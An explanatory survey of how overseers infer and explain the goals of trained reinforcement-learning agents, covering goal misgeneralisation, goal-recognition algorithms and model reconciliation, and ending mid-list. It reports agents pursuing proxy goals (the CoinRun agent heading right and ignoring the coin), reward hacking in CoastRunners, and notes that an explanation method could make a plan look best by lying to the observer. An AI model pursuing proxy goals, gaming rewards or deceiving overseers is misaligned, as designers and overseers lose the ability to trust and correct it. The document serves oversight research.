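# How to explain what a learned agent is trying to do over time

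## What an overseer asks about an agent that acts over many steps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. After each action, the agent's situation changes and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward in the long run. The result is usually a neural network that picks one action at a time. An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for what the agent does, often needs to know which outcome a series of actions leads towards and why the agent takes that route. Neither is written explicitly in the network. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions towards a stated goal, have ways of answering such questions about their own programs and about agents they can only watch. Researchers disagree about how far those methods carry over to a trained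 network.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The best-known illustration of the problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin. A generator supplies as many different levels as the experimenter wants.

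Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. Then they put the coin in random places, always within reach. The agent still dodged obstacles and crossed the levels well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. A later version of the paper gave this kind of failure its current name, goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward in training.

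In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted coins. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13%. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's coins happened to lie in its path. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

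Training favoured neither "get the coin" nor "reach the right-hand end", because both called for the same behaviour and earned the same reward in the training levels. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ a rival. An agent misgeneralises if its behaviour is close to the best possible under both R and R′ in the training levels, but only under R′ when the levels change.

The confusion is easy to remove once someone has spotted it. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the failures became rarer as that share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere. It is harder for an overseer to notice beforehand that two goals fit the training equally well.

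The CoinRun result is early and comes from a small network in a game that the experimenters had altered to bring out the failure. Later work has measured how much variety in the training levels is needed to prevent it. For *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a rival goal required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept following the rival goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

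Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that ordinary training allows this. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that always follows the rival goal loses at most 1 in each level that distinguishes the goals. If such levels make up at most a fraction ε of training, the policy loses at most ε on average, so training can accept it. The researchers had more success when a second program kept selecting levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. That method also failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, and they describe the problem as open.

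### Designer's goal, reward and pursued goal

An agent's "objective" can mean the goal the designer intended, the reward given in training, or the goal the agent pursues. In CoinRun, the reward matches the designer's goal, but the agent pursues a different one. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the agent pursued the reward, but the reward didn't match the designers' goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

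Koch and colleagues add a case in which an agent pursued a means as if it were the goal. They rewarded the agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

| Case | Goal the designer meant | Reward in training | Goal the agent pursued |
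|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Collect the coin | Collecting the coin | Reach the right-hand end |
| CoastRunners | Finish the race | Points for hitting targets | Hit the same targets repeatedly |
| Keys and chests, keys plentiful | Open chests | Each chest opened | Collect keys, and open some chests |

The last column is based on the assumption that an agent outside its training conditions still pursues something, rather than behaving erratically. Brown and Young (2026) tested this on 108 agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then offered every agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object it reached first. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score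 per object should account for all its choices, with the probability of choosing A over B equal to σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time.

So these agents did have fairly stable preferences, at least in small mazes, but those preferences are much harder to guess from the reward. Brown and Young found that shape generally affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and that features rewarded in the first round of training still had some effect after the second. Koch and colleagues had seen colour matter more than shape in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem.

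### The basic terms on a nine-square grid

In this example, a robot stands in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid, a parcel lies in the top-right square, and there is a puddle in the middle. The first five terms below follow *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers. The other three come from planning.

- A state is the information that describes the situation at one moment. Here it is the square the robot occupies.
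- An action is one of the choices open to the agent: up, down, left or right.
- The reward is the number that follows an action. Say that every move brings −1, entering the puddle a further −3, and reaching the parcel +10.
- A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A table with one entry per square would do here. In CoinRun a neural network does the same job from the image on the screen.
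- A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a state under a given policy. On the best route it is 9 when the robot is one move from the parcel, and 6 at the start.
- A task model describes what each action requires, what it changes and what it costs. "Up" requires a square above, moves the robot one row, and costs 1, or 4 if the move ends in the puddle.
- A plan is a sequence of future actions meant to reach a goal, such as up, up, right, right.
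- A planner is a program that computes a plan from a task model, a starting state and a stated goal, in this case "the robot is on the parcel's square".

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write the task model as a function δ that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost. A plan π with actions a₁ to aₙ then satisfies δ(π, I) = ⟨G, Σcᵢ⟩, which means that it leads from the initial state I to the goal state G and that its cost is the sum of its steps' costs. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost.

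An agent's value function, which shows the states the network rates highly, can suggest a different goal from the one its policy pursues. Koch and colleagues found this in CoinRun, where one network produced both the policy and a value estimate. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it, which suggests the goal "reach the end wall". But when they made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Training uses the value estimate to adjust the policy, but the policy does not use it to choose actions, and here the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

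### Three questions

Suppose a trained network controls the robot, and the overseer sees the robot go up, up, right, right. The overseer can ask what the robot is trying to reach, since both the parcel and the top-right corner would explain the moves. The overseer can also ask why the robot took this route, and why it did not take another, such as up, right, up, right, which is just as short. Planning researchers call the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil".

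Research on trained agents deals more with actions than with goals. Saulières sorts the methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or the choice of one action, with no separate category for the agent's goal. Yet the answer to "what is it after?" affects the answers to the overseer's other two questions, because a route that makes sense for reaching the corner may not make sense for fetching the parcel.

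### What a planner supplies

If a planner controls the robot, the overseer can look up the goal, because someone had to write it down before the planner could start. The overseer can also read the task model to see that the two moves up bring the robot to the top row, from which it can reach the parcel without touching the puddle. Running the alternative plan (up, right, up, right) through the same model shows that it crosses the puddle and has a cost of 7, compared with 4 for the chosen plan.

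The overseer can also check that no better plan exists. The parcel is two rows and two columns away, every move covers one row or one column, and every move costs at least 1, so no plan can cost less than 4. (Right, right, up, up also costs 4, so that route is equally good.) This proof applies only to the model, so it shows nothing about the real floor if the puddle has dried up. Many planners also produce a good plan without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

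A trained policy comes with none of this. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) contrasts learners, which derive a function from data or experience, with solvers, which compute an answer to each new problem from a model. According to Geffner, learning has had great success but produces black boxes that lack the transparency and generality of model-based programs. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) defines a model-free agent as one that selects actions without a model "and, therefore, without a plan". This definition does not settle whether a network trained without an explicit model can come to compute something like a plan internally, which only experiments can show.

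Someone has to provide a planner with a task model, and in the worst case the planner's computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the problem. The CoinRun agent learned from screen images and reward alone, without a task model.

### The origin of explainable planning

Explainable planning took shape as a research area around 2017, partly in response to an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. That programme concentrated on machine learning. David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory remarked that it "could have been called XML rather than XAI" in the abstract of an invited talk for the first workshop on explainable planning. The workshop was held in Delft in June 2018 and is documented by ICAPS (2018), the main conference on automated planning.

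Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that planning was better placed than deep learning to meet the demand. Their main reason was the task model, which by convention contains "axioms, not advice". It describes what actions do and leaves the choice among them to the planner, so a user can understand it without knowing how the planner works. They also said that most planners make each choice by a fixed and repeatable rule. The ICAPS (2019) call for papers for the second workshop similarly described model-based approaches as "arguably better suited" to explanation than learning-based ones.

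The founders did not think that a transparent algorithm explains itself. Fox and colleagues warned that "because it got me closer to the goal" tells the questioner nothing new. They listed six questions for a planner to deal with:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else?
- Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan now?
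- Why do I not need to replan now?

None of the six questions is about what the goal is. An overseer doesn't need to ask that about a planner, and this is the largest difference between the planning setting and overseeing a trained network.

In one example from Fox and colleagues, a user asks why the first of two planetary rovers, and not the second, took a rock sample. The researchers removed that action from the planner's options and reran the planner. The new plan took about 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original. They conceded that "the alternative is worse" is not a very satisfying answer. The fuller reason was that the task model allowed the first rover no other useful job.

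Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that earlier systems justified a plan using their own model of the task, although the person listening often understands the task differently. The paper calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. A follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), compares the older explanations to a debugging system for expert users.

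### Five views of what an explanation should be

Researchers differ on what would count as an answer to the overseer, and their positions fall into five views.

- Goal recognition treats the goal as something to infer from the agent's actions, by working out which candidate goal would make those actions a sensible way to proceed.
- Model reconciliation holds that people find a plan puzzling because their model of the task differs from the agent's, and that an explanation should correct their model until the plan looks best in it.
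- The contrastive view, which *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops for planners, turns the user's "why not?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem and compares the plan that results with the original.
- A mechanistic view holds that the explanation must identify the plan, if there is one, in the internal activity of the network that produced the behaviour.
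- On an interpretive view, which Koch and colleagues adopted for their CoinRun agent, a goal is a description that an observer uses because it helps to predict behaviour, whether or not anything in the network represents it.

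## Inferring the goal from the agent's actions

Someone who knows what an agent can do, and how much effort each action takes, can often infer its goal from a few actions. Goal recognition automates this inference. A program takes a list of candidate goals and a record of the agent's actions, usually called a trace, and returns the goal or goals that best explain those actions.

Inferring the goal from actions requires no access to the agent's network, so an overseer can apply the method to a system that someone else owns. It also works whether or not the network contains anything like a plan. The overseer can check the result by inferring a goal from the first half of a run and testing whether it predicts the second half. In Brown and Young's maze agents, scores fitted to part of the agents' choices predicted most of the rest, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

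### From plan libraries to planners

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a logical theory of plan recognition. In their theory, an observer starts with a taxonomy of which small actions can be part of which larger activities, and deduces which activities could include everything seen so far. If several activities remain possible, the observer can still conclude whatever is true of all of them.

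Many later systems also relied on a library of plans for each goal. Someone has to write the library, and the program cannot recognise a plan that is missing from it. Agents that pursue two goals at once are a further problem, because combining a plan for each goal does not always produce a plan that achieves both.

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a task model and a planner. They keep a candidate goal if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the observed order. Other actions may come in between, so the observer need not have seen everything. To test a goal, they add the observations to it as extra things to achieve, then use the planner to check that the lowest possible cost has not gone up.

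One of their examples uses six lettered blocks in a single stack, reading S, T, A, R, E, Y from the top. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it lift T off A, later lift R off E, and then later pick T up from the table. The lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14, but only for "tray" does a plan with that cost include all three actions, so the observer infers that the goal is "tray".

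This test assumes that the agent is perfectly efficient, so a single wasted step can rule out the true goal. It also does not rank the remaining goals.

### Ranking goals by cost

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability for each goal. In their example, an agent wanders across a grid to one of six possible destinations. Its path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, so the earlier method would reject all six.

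In the new method, the planner solves two problems for each candidate goal G. It finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations O and the cheapest plan that does not. Let D be the first cost minus the second. The probability of seeing O from an agent that wants G is then

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

where β is a positive number that expresses how strongly the agent avoids needless cost. The formula follows from the assumption that the probability of a plan falls exponentially with its cost. On that assumption, the odds of O against not-O are exp(−βD), and since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the formula follows. Bayes' rule turns the result into a probability for each goal: multiply P(O|G) by the prior probability of G, then divide by the sum of these products over all the candidates.

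Suppose an agent starts in the corner of a grid, at (0,0), and receives a reward of −1 for every step. It may be heading for A at (4,0), B at (0,4) or C at (4,4). The observer initially considers the three goals equally likely and sets β to 1. The agent takes one step right, then one step up.

| Observed so far | Goal | Cheapest plan that fits | Cheapest plan that does not | D | P(O given G) | Probability of the goal |
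|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Right | B | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Right | C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Right, up | A | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Right, up | B | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Right, up | C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A step right is a good start toward both A and C, but it makes A clearly the more likely goal. An agent heading for A has to go right or take a two-step detour, whereas an agent heading for C could just as well have gone up. The step up reverses this, because it is a detour on the way to A but adds no steps on the way to C.

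The choice of β affects how quickly the observer becomes confident. With β at 2, the first step alone would put A at 0.65 and B at 0.01. With β close to 0, the observer would learn almost nothing from the agent's actions.

Ramírez and Geffner point out that the formula is an approximation. It compares only the best plan on each side and ignores how many plans there are. In the grid, 70 shortest routes lead to C, and 20 begin with right and then up. An agent picking among them at random would begin that way with a probability of about 0.29, but the formula gives 0.50. The approximation is most accurate when each side has one plan that is clearly better than the others.

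The researchers tried the method on six kinds of task, including a block-tower task with 20 candidate words and a hacking task with 15 candidate combinations of attacks. They gave the program only a sample of the actions in a plan. When an exact planner computed the costs and the program received half the actions, the true goal ranked first or tied for first in every problem. Ties were common when the program received few actions. With a tenth of the actions in the block task, an average of six words tied for first.

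This precision takes time because the planner has to solve two problems for each candidate. The exact planner needed about 24 minutes for a typical block problem with half the actions visible. A fast planner that stopped at its first plan took 53 seconds, but it put the true word at the top only 54% of the time. A version that kept improving its plans for up to four minutes did as well as the exact planner.

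### Inverse planning and human judgement

Cognitive scientists reached a similar method while studying how people infer each other's goals. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people do this by running planning in reverse. An observer considers how a roughly rational agent would act for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to judge how likely each goal is, given what the agent does.

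Their model of the agent uses a softmax choice rule, also known as a Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, write it as

π(a|s) ∝ exp(α[R(s,a,s′) + V(s′)])

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, R is the reward for the step to the next state s′, and V is the value function. A higher α means the agent makes fewer mistakes.

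Suppose every step on the grid above has a reward of −1, so that V is minus the remaining distance, and α is 1. After the first step right, the probabilities are the same as before, at 0.59 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.33 for C. After the step up, the softmax rule gives 0.24 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.61 for C, while the cost formula gave 0.16 for both A and B. The cost formula scores the two steps together, and together they are equally wasteful for A and for B. The softmax rule scores each step against the alternatives open at that moment. At (1,0), an agent that wanted A would have had one clearly best move, and this agent did not take it, but its first step still counts as evidence for A.

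Models of this family closely predict people's own judgements about goals, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. This is evidence that people infer goals from behaviour in roughly the same way, and matching their judgements is a reasonable standard for an overseer's program where people judge well. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related method, recovers a whole reward function from behaviour, though many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

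A practical drawback of the softmax model is that the observer needs V for every state and every candidate goal before watching any actions, and one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test tasks has about 10³⁰ states. The model also accounts for only one kind of error, in which the agent knows the best course of action but occasionally fails to follow it.

### Agents that plan badly or fail

Many real errors are planning errors. In a game that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a maze to fetch one of three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. A short-sighted agent may use its only key on the first door to the blue gem, then find a second door that it can no longer open. People watching can easily tell that it was trying to get the blue gem, but a method that computes the best plan for reaching each goal has trouble inferring this, because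 no plan can now reach the blue gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model the agent as a planner with limited patience. It works as follows:

- The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it acts.
- It searches for a plan with a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. Ordinary A* always explores the most promising state next. Here the chance of exploring a state is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the estimated total cost of a plan through that state and γ sets the amount of noise.
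- When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found.
- It plans again when that plan ends or when something unexpected happens.

The observer's program infers the goal with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It runs many copies of this imaginary agent, each with its own goal and partial plan. After each observation, the program gives more weight to the copies whose behaviour matches it. From time to time it drops poor matches and duplicates good ones, and it can bring back a goal it dropped earlier. The estimated probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by copies with that goal. Because each copy plans only a few steps ahead, the program never has to solve the whole task.

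In a small pilot, eight people watched ten runs of the gem game, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The algorithm's estimates correlated with the average human judgement at r = 0.89. A softmax model reached only 0.51, even though the researchers had given it all the runs in advance. In one run, the agent turned back to collect a second key. The human judgements and the new algorithm's estimates changed at that point, but the softmax model kept favouring the wrong gem because it assigns a fairly high probability to undoing an earlier step by mistake.

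The accuracy results are more mixed. The new algorithm ranked the true gem first in 74% of problems after a quarter of the run, and this figure did not rise later in the run. The softmax model with advance knowledge rose from 44% to 80% over the same period. In a hacking task with 20 possible goals, advance knowledge gave the softmax model a clear lead throughout. But no real observer would have that knowledge, and without it the softmax model did no better than chance in either task. The softmax model also took nearly an hour to prepare for the gem game, compared with about three seconds for the new algorithm.

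Alanqary and colleagues extended this work to agents that plan too few steps ahead, carry out actions they did not intend, or temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" may stack the blocks as "paer" before it corrects itself. At that point the softmax model rates "reap" as the more likely goal, since it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". People infer that the goal is "pear", as does a model that allows for confused goals.

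The researchers analysed the judgements of 18 people in the gem game and 27 in the block game. Their full model's correlation with the average judgement was 0.87 in the gem game and 0.86 in the block game, higher than that of the softmax model or of versions that left out one of the three types of mistake. They had tuned every model to fit the human answers, but the full model still did best under most other settings. But simpler models did slightly better on runs in the gem game where the agent only took a false step, and the softmax model did well on runs in the block game where the agent undid a planning error within a move or two.

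These correlations measure agreement with people, which is useful to an overseer only if people are right about the agent. The participants judged agents whose errors resembled their own. A neural network may fail in ways that no human planner would, and an observer that relies on a model of human error could then infer the wrong goal with some confidence.

### Learned policies instead of a task model

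All the methods so far need a task model, which an expert usually writes by hand. Writing one may be impossible for a robot that acts on camera images. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement by having the observer learn from practice in the environment. They trained a separate agent for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Then they asked which of these agents would have been most likely to behave like the observed one.

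What each training run produces is a Q-function, a table that estimates the future reward of every action in every state. The researchers tried three ways of comparing such a table with a trace:

- Add up the Q-values of the observed actions, and choose the goal with the highest total.
- Turn the Q-values into a policy, and measure how far that policy departs from the observed actions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions.
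- Find the first observed action to which the policy gives a probability of 10% or less, and choose the goal for which this happens latest.

They tested these on 210 problems with four candidate goals each, drawn from a block-stacking task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and movement on a grid. For comparison, they ran Ramírez and Geffner's planner method on the same problems. The scores below are F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a program names the true goal and lower when it names others. The third measure, which was the weakest on the grid, is left out. In the noisy runs, the agent took two wrong steps and two more to recover.

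| Task | Noise | Total Q-value | Policy divergence | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | No | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi | No | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Grid | No | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Blocks | Yes | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi | Yes | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Grid | Yes | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

No single measure was best throughout. Without noise, the divergence measure beat the planner in all three tasks. With noise, the planner beat it in two, and on the grid the planner beat both learned measures. The planner's low scores need some interpretation, because it named the true goal in nearly every noise-free problem but often named others alongside it when the trace did not distinguish them. An overseer may well prefer such a tie to a single confident answer.

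Training an agent for each goal takes longer than running a planner for each goal, but it happens only once, and the program can then score each new observation almost instantly. The training need not be thorough. Amado and colleagues stopped after 500 episodes per goal, whether or not the agent had learned the task well. Someone overseeing a trained network can usually train these agents in an existing simulator, the one in which the network itself was trained.

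The method still assumes that the observed agent behaves like an efficient learner. *GRAIL*, by Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), drops this assumption too. Their example is a person who can walk to the grocery store by two equally short routes and always takes the one through the park. If this person sets off along the other route, an observer who assumes only efficiency will consider the store as likely a destination as before, but one who knows the habit will conclude that the person is going somewhere else, perhaps to work.

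Elhadad and colleagues train one policy per goal by imitation, using recorded examples of the agent pursuing that goal, including its detours and habits. To infer the goal behind a new trace, the program compares the actions each policy would take with those the agent took, and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

Knowing an agent's habits helps most when those habits affect its route. In a small grid world with two goals and an agent that had a preferred route to each, the imitation policies identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40% of the path. Amado and colleagues' earlier method scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In a harder test, the agent made pointless turns on the way to one of six goals, and the observer saw 30% of the path. The best imitation method had an F-score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the earlier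 method. When the agent took efficient routes and had only two or four possible goals, the earlier method did better however much of the path the observer saw, though often only slightly.

This method requires a set of examples for each goal, seven per goal in the grid world and 150 per goal for a simulated robot arm. An observer can collect a person's walks to the grocery and walks to work, but when a network's goal is in doubt, nobody has runs labelled with the goal it was pursuing. The overseer could train a stand-in agent for each candidate goal, but a stand-in may learn something other than what its reward suggests, as the CoinRun agent did.

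Training a policy for every candidate goal also takes more computation as the list grows. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) instead use a single network that takes the candidate goal as part of its input. Their observer watches several agents and has to infer both which agents are on the same team and what each team's goal is. In their block-stacking test, this allows more than seven million combinations at every step. The network gives the probability of each agent's observed action under a given team and goal, and the program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities.

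A combination's total is the sum of its teams' totals, so the program can discard a whole way of dividing the agents into teams if its best possible total is too low. By the last step it had to assemble only ten complete combinations, and it still returned the same top ten as an exhaustive search. Whether the top combination is the true one depends on how well the network predicts the agents.

### When the true goal is not on the list

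Every method in this section chooses from a list of goals that someone supplies, and the probabilities it returns add up to 1 over that list. If the true goal is missing, the method still divides all of the probability among the listed goals.

The grid shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the agent that went right and then up has reached its goal, (1,1), one step diagonally from its start. The observer, who considers only A, B and C, gives C a probability of 0.68. If (1,1) is added as a fourth candidate with the same prior as the others, the same actions give C and (1,1) a probability of 0.40 each.

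The values of P(O|G), before Bayes' rule rescales them, can warn an observer that no listed goal explains the agent's behaviour well. Suppose the agent steps right and then back left. This adds two steps to the route to any of the three candidate goals, so P(O|G) is only 0.12 for each. After rescaling, each goal has a probability of one third, as if the observer had seen nothing. But the values give no warning when an unlisted goal has so far called for the same actions as a listed one. This happens in the case of (1,1), where the agent's two steps are also a perfectly efficient start towards C.

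The researchers acknowledge that relying on a fixed list of goals is a limitation. Elhadad and colleagues call handling goals outside the list an important next step, and suggest methods that detect unfamiliar behaviour or generate new candidates during inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the list with a grammar that could build an unlimited number of goals from simpler parts. Alanqary and colleagues note that their model does not cover how people come up with candidate goals.

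Some recent work lets the list of candidate goals change. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides software for testing programs that first learn an environment and then receive a new set of goals to choose from. Several of the included programs can adapt to new goals without training a separate policy for each. This helps an overseer who thinks of another possible goal halfway through, but the overseer still has to think of it. In CoinRun, the designers had little reason to list "reach the right-hand end" before they saw the agent do it.

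The objection is serious, but it matters more for some uses than for others. A list of candidate goals is enough when the overseer wants to know whether an agent is pursuing the intended goal or a particular alternative that has caused trouble before, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the agent has no unwelcome goals.

### Planner bias in the test data

Published accuracy figures also depend on whose behaviour the programs had to recognise. In most planning research, the "agent" is another planner, and the test data contain one trace per problem. Several equally good plans can usually reach the same goal, but a given planner tends to produce certain kinds of plan. A recogniser may therefore do well on that planner's plans and poorly on an agent that reaches the same goal another way.

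*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by generating five different plans for each goal and testing a well-known recogniser based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In one block-stacking example, the recogniser was given half the actions from each of five plans for the same tower, and it identified the tower from only one of the plans.

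Across the whole data set, they counted the recogniser as successful on a goal only if it was right for a required share of the five plans. They then gradually raised that share and measured precision, the proportion of the goals it named that were correct. With a tenth of the actions visible, precision fell from 81% under the loosest requirement to 13% when the recogniser had to be right for all five plans. It fell from 91% to 54% with half the actions visible, and only from 95% to 93% with every action visible.

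Some of this decline comes from the stricter standard, since any program that sometimes errs will get all five cases right less often than a single one. The study tested only one recogniser, so we can't tell from it how much planner bias has inflated the scores of other recognisers. But it does show that recognising a goal from one route is weak evidence that a program will recognise it from the other routes, especially when the observer sees only fragments of the route.

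Fewer tests use agents that learned their behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included some reinforcement learning agents that followed the softmax rule. Three quarters of the way through each run, their algorithm ranked the true goal first in 58% of gem problems and 82% of block problems. Elhadad and colleagues used a trained agent for the robot arm. Given 2% of each movement, their imitation policies identified the target better than an earlier method that had learned from reward, with F-scores up to about 0.4 higher when the movements were noisy. In both studies the researchers gave the agent a goal from the list and counted an answer as correct if it named that goal. An agent that had learned some other goal would need a different kind of test.

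## Explaining a plan by correcting the observer's model of the task

Goal recognition is for an observer who does not know an agent's goal. But an observer who knows the goal can still find the agent's plan strange. Model reconciliation, which Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati developed at Arizona State University, explains the plan by supplying the facts missing from the observer's model of the task.

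*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* argues that the best available plan needs no explanation for a person who has the same model of the task as the agent and can plan equally well. If such a plan puzzles someone, either they cannot work out the best plan or their model differs from the agent's. Model reconciliation deals with differences between the models, which may concern the goal, the current situation or what the actions do.

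### The Fetch robot's extra step

Fetch is a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down. In the researchers' example, it has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, put down the block. The observer expects three steps and sees no reason for the tuck, because three facts are missing from the observer's model:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
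- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot also has a separate crouch action, which only lowers the torso. Every action has a cost of 1. The example reflects the robot's real design, because a Fetch that drives with its arm out can topple over. The paper includes a photograph of one that cracked its head.

Telling the observer that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the robot's plan. With that correction, every plan in the observer's model has at least four steps, so none is shorter than the robot's.

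### The formal problem

Write M_R for the robot's task model and M_H for the model that the observer ascribes to the robot. (What the observer could carry with their own arms has no bearing on M_H.) Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not reach the goal there, and let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R). An explanation is a set of changes E that makes the plan work in the observer's model and gives

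C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

After these changes, the observer's model contains no better plan either.

*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) breaks each model into a list of small entries so that a program can search for E. Each entry specifies a fact that holds at the start, a fact the goal includes, a fact an action requires, a fact an action makes true or false, or an action's cost. Each change adds or deletes one entry and must bring the observer's list closer to the robot's. The researchers point out that without this rule, the same method could make the plan look best by lying to the observer.

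The robot's model can still be wrong under this rule. If its map wrongly shows a corridor as closed, the explanation for taking the long way round will include the same mistake. But the overseer will at least learn which map entry the plan depended on, and can then check it.

### Four kinds of explanation

The observer in the Fetch example may know any combination of the three facts, which gives eight possible models.

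| What the observer knows | Shortest plan in the observer's model | The robot's four-step plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 3 steps | Works, but is one step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 steps | Works, and nothing is shorter |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 steps | Fails, because the torso is still up |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps | Works, but is one step too long |
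| Moving requires both a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 steps | Fails, because the torso is still up |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps | Works, and nothing is shorter |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | 4 steps | Works, and nothing is shorter |
| All three facts | 4 steps | Works, and nothing is shorter |

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation by how much they tell the observer:

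- A model patch explanation gives every difference between the two models, which here means all three facts. It always makes the plan look best, but it can be very long.
- A plan patch explanation gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan. Here it also contains all three facts, since they all concern moving or tucking.
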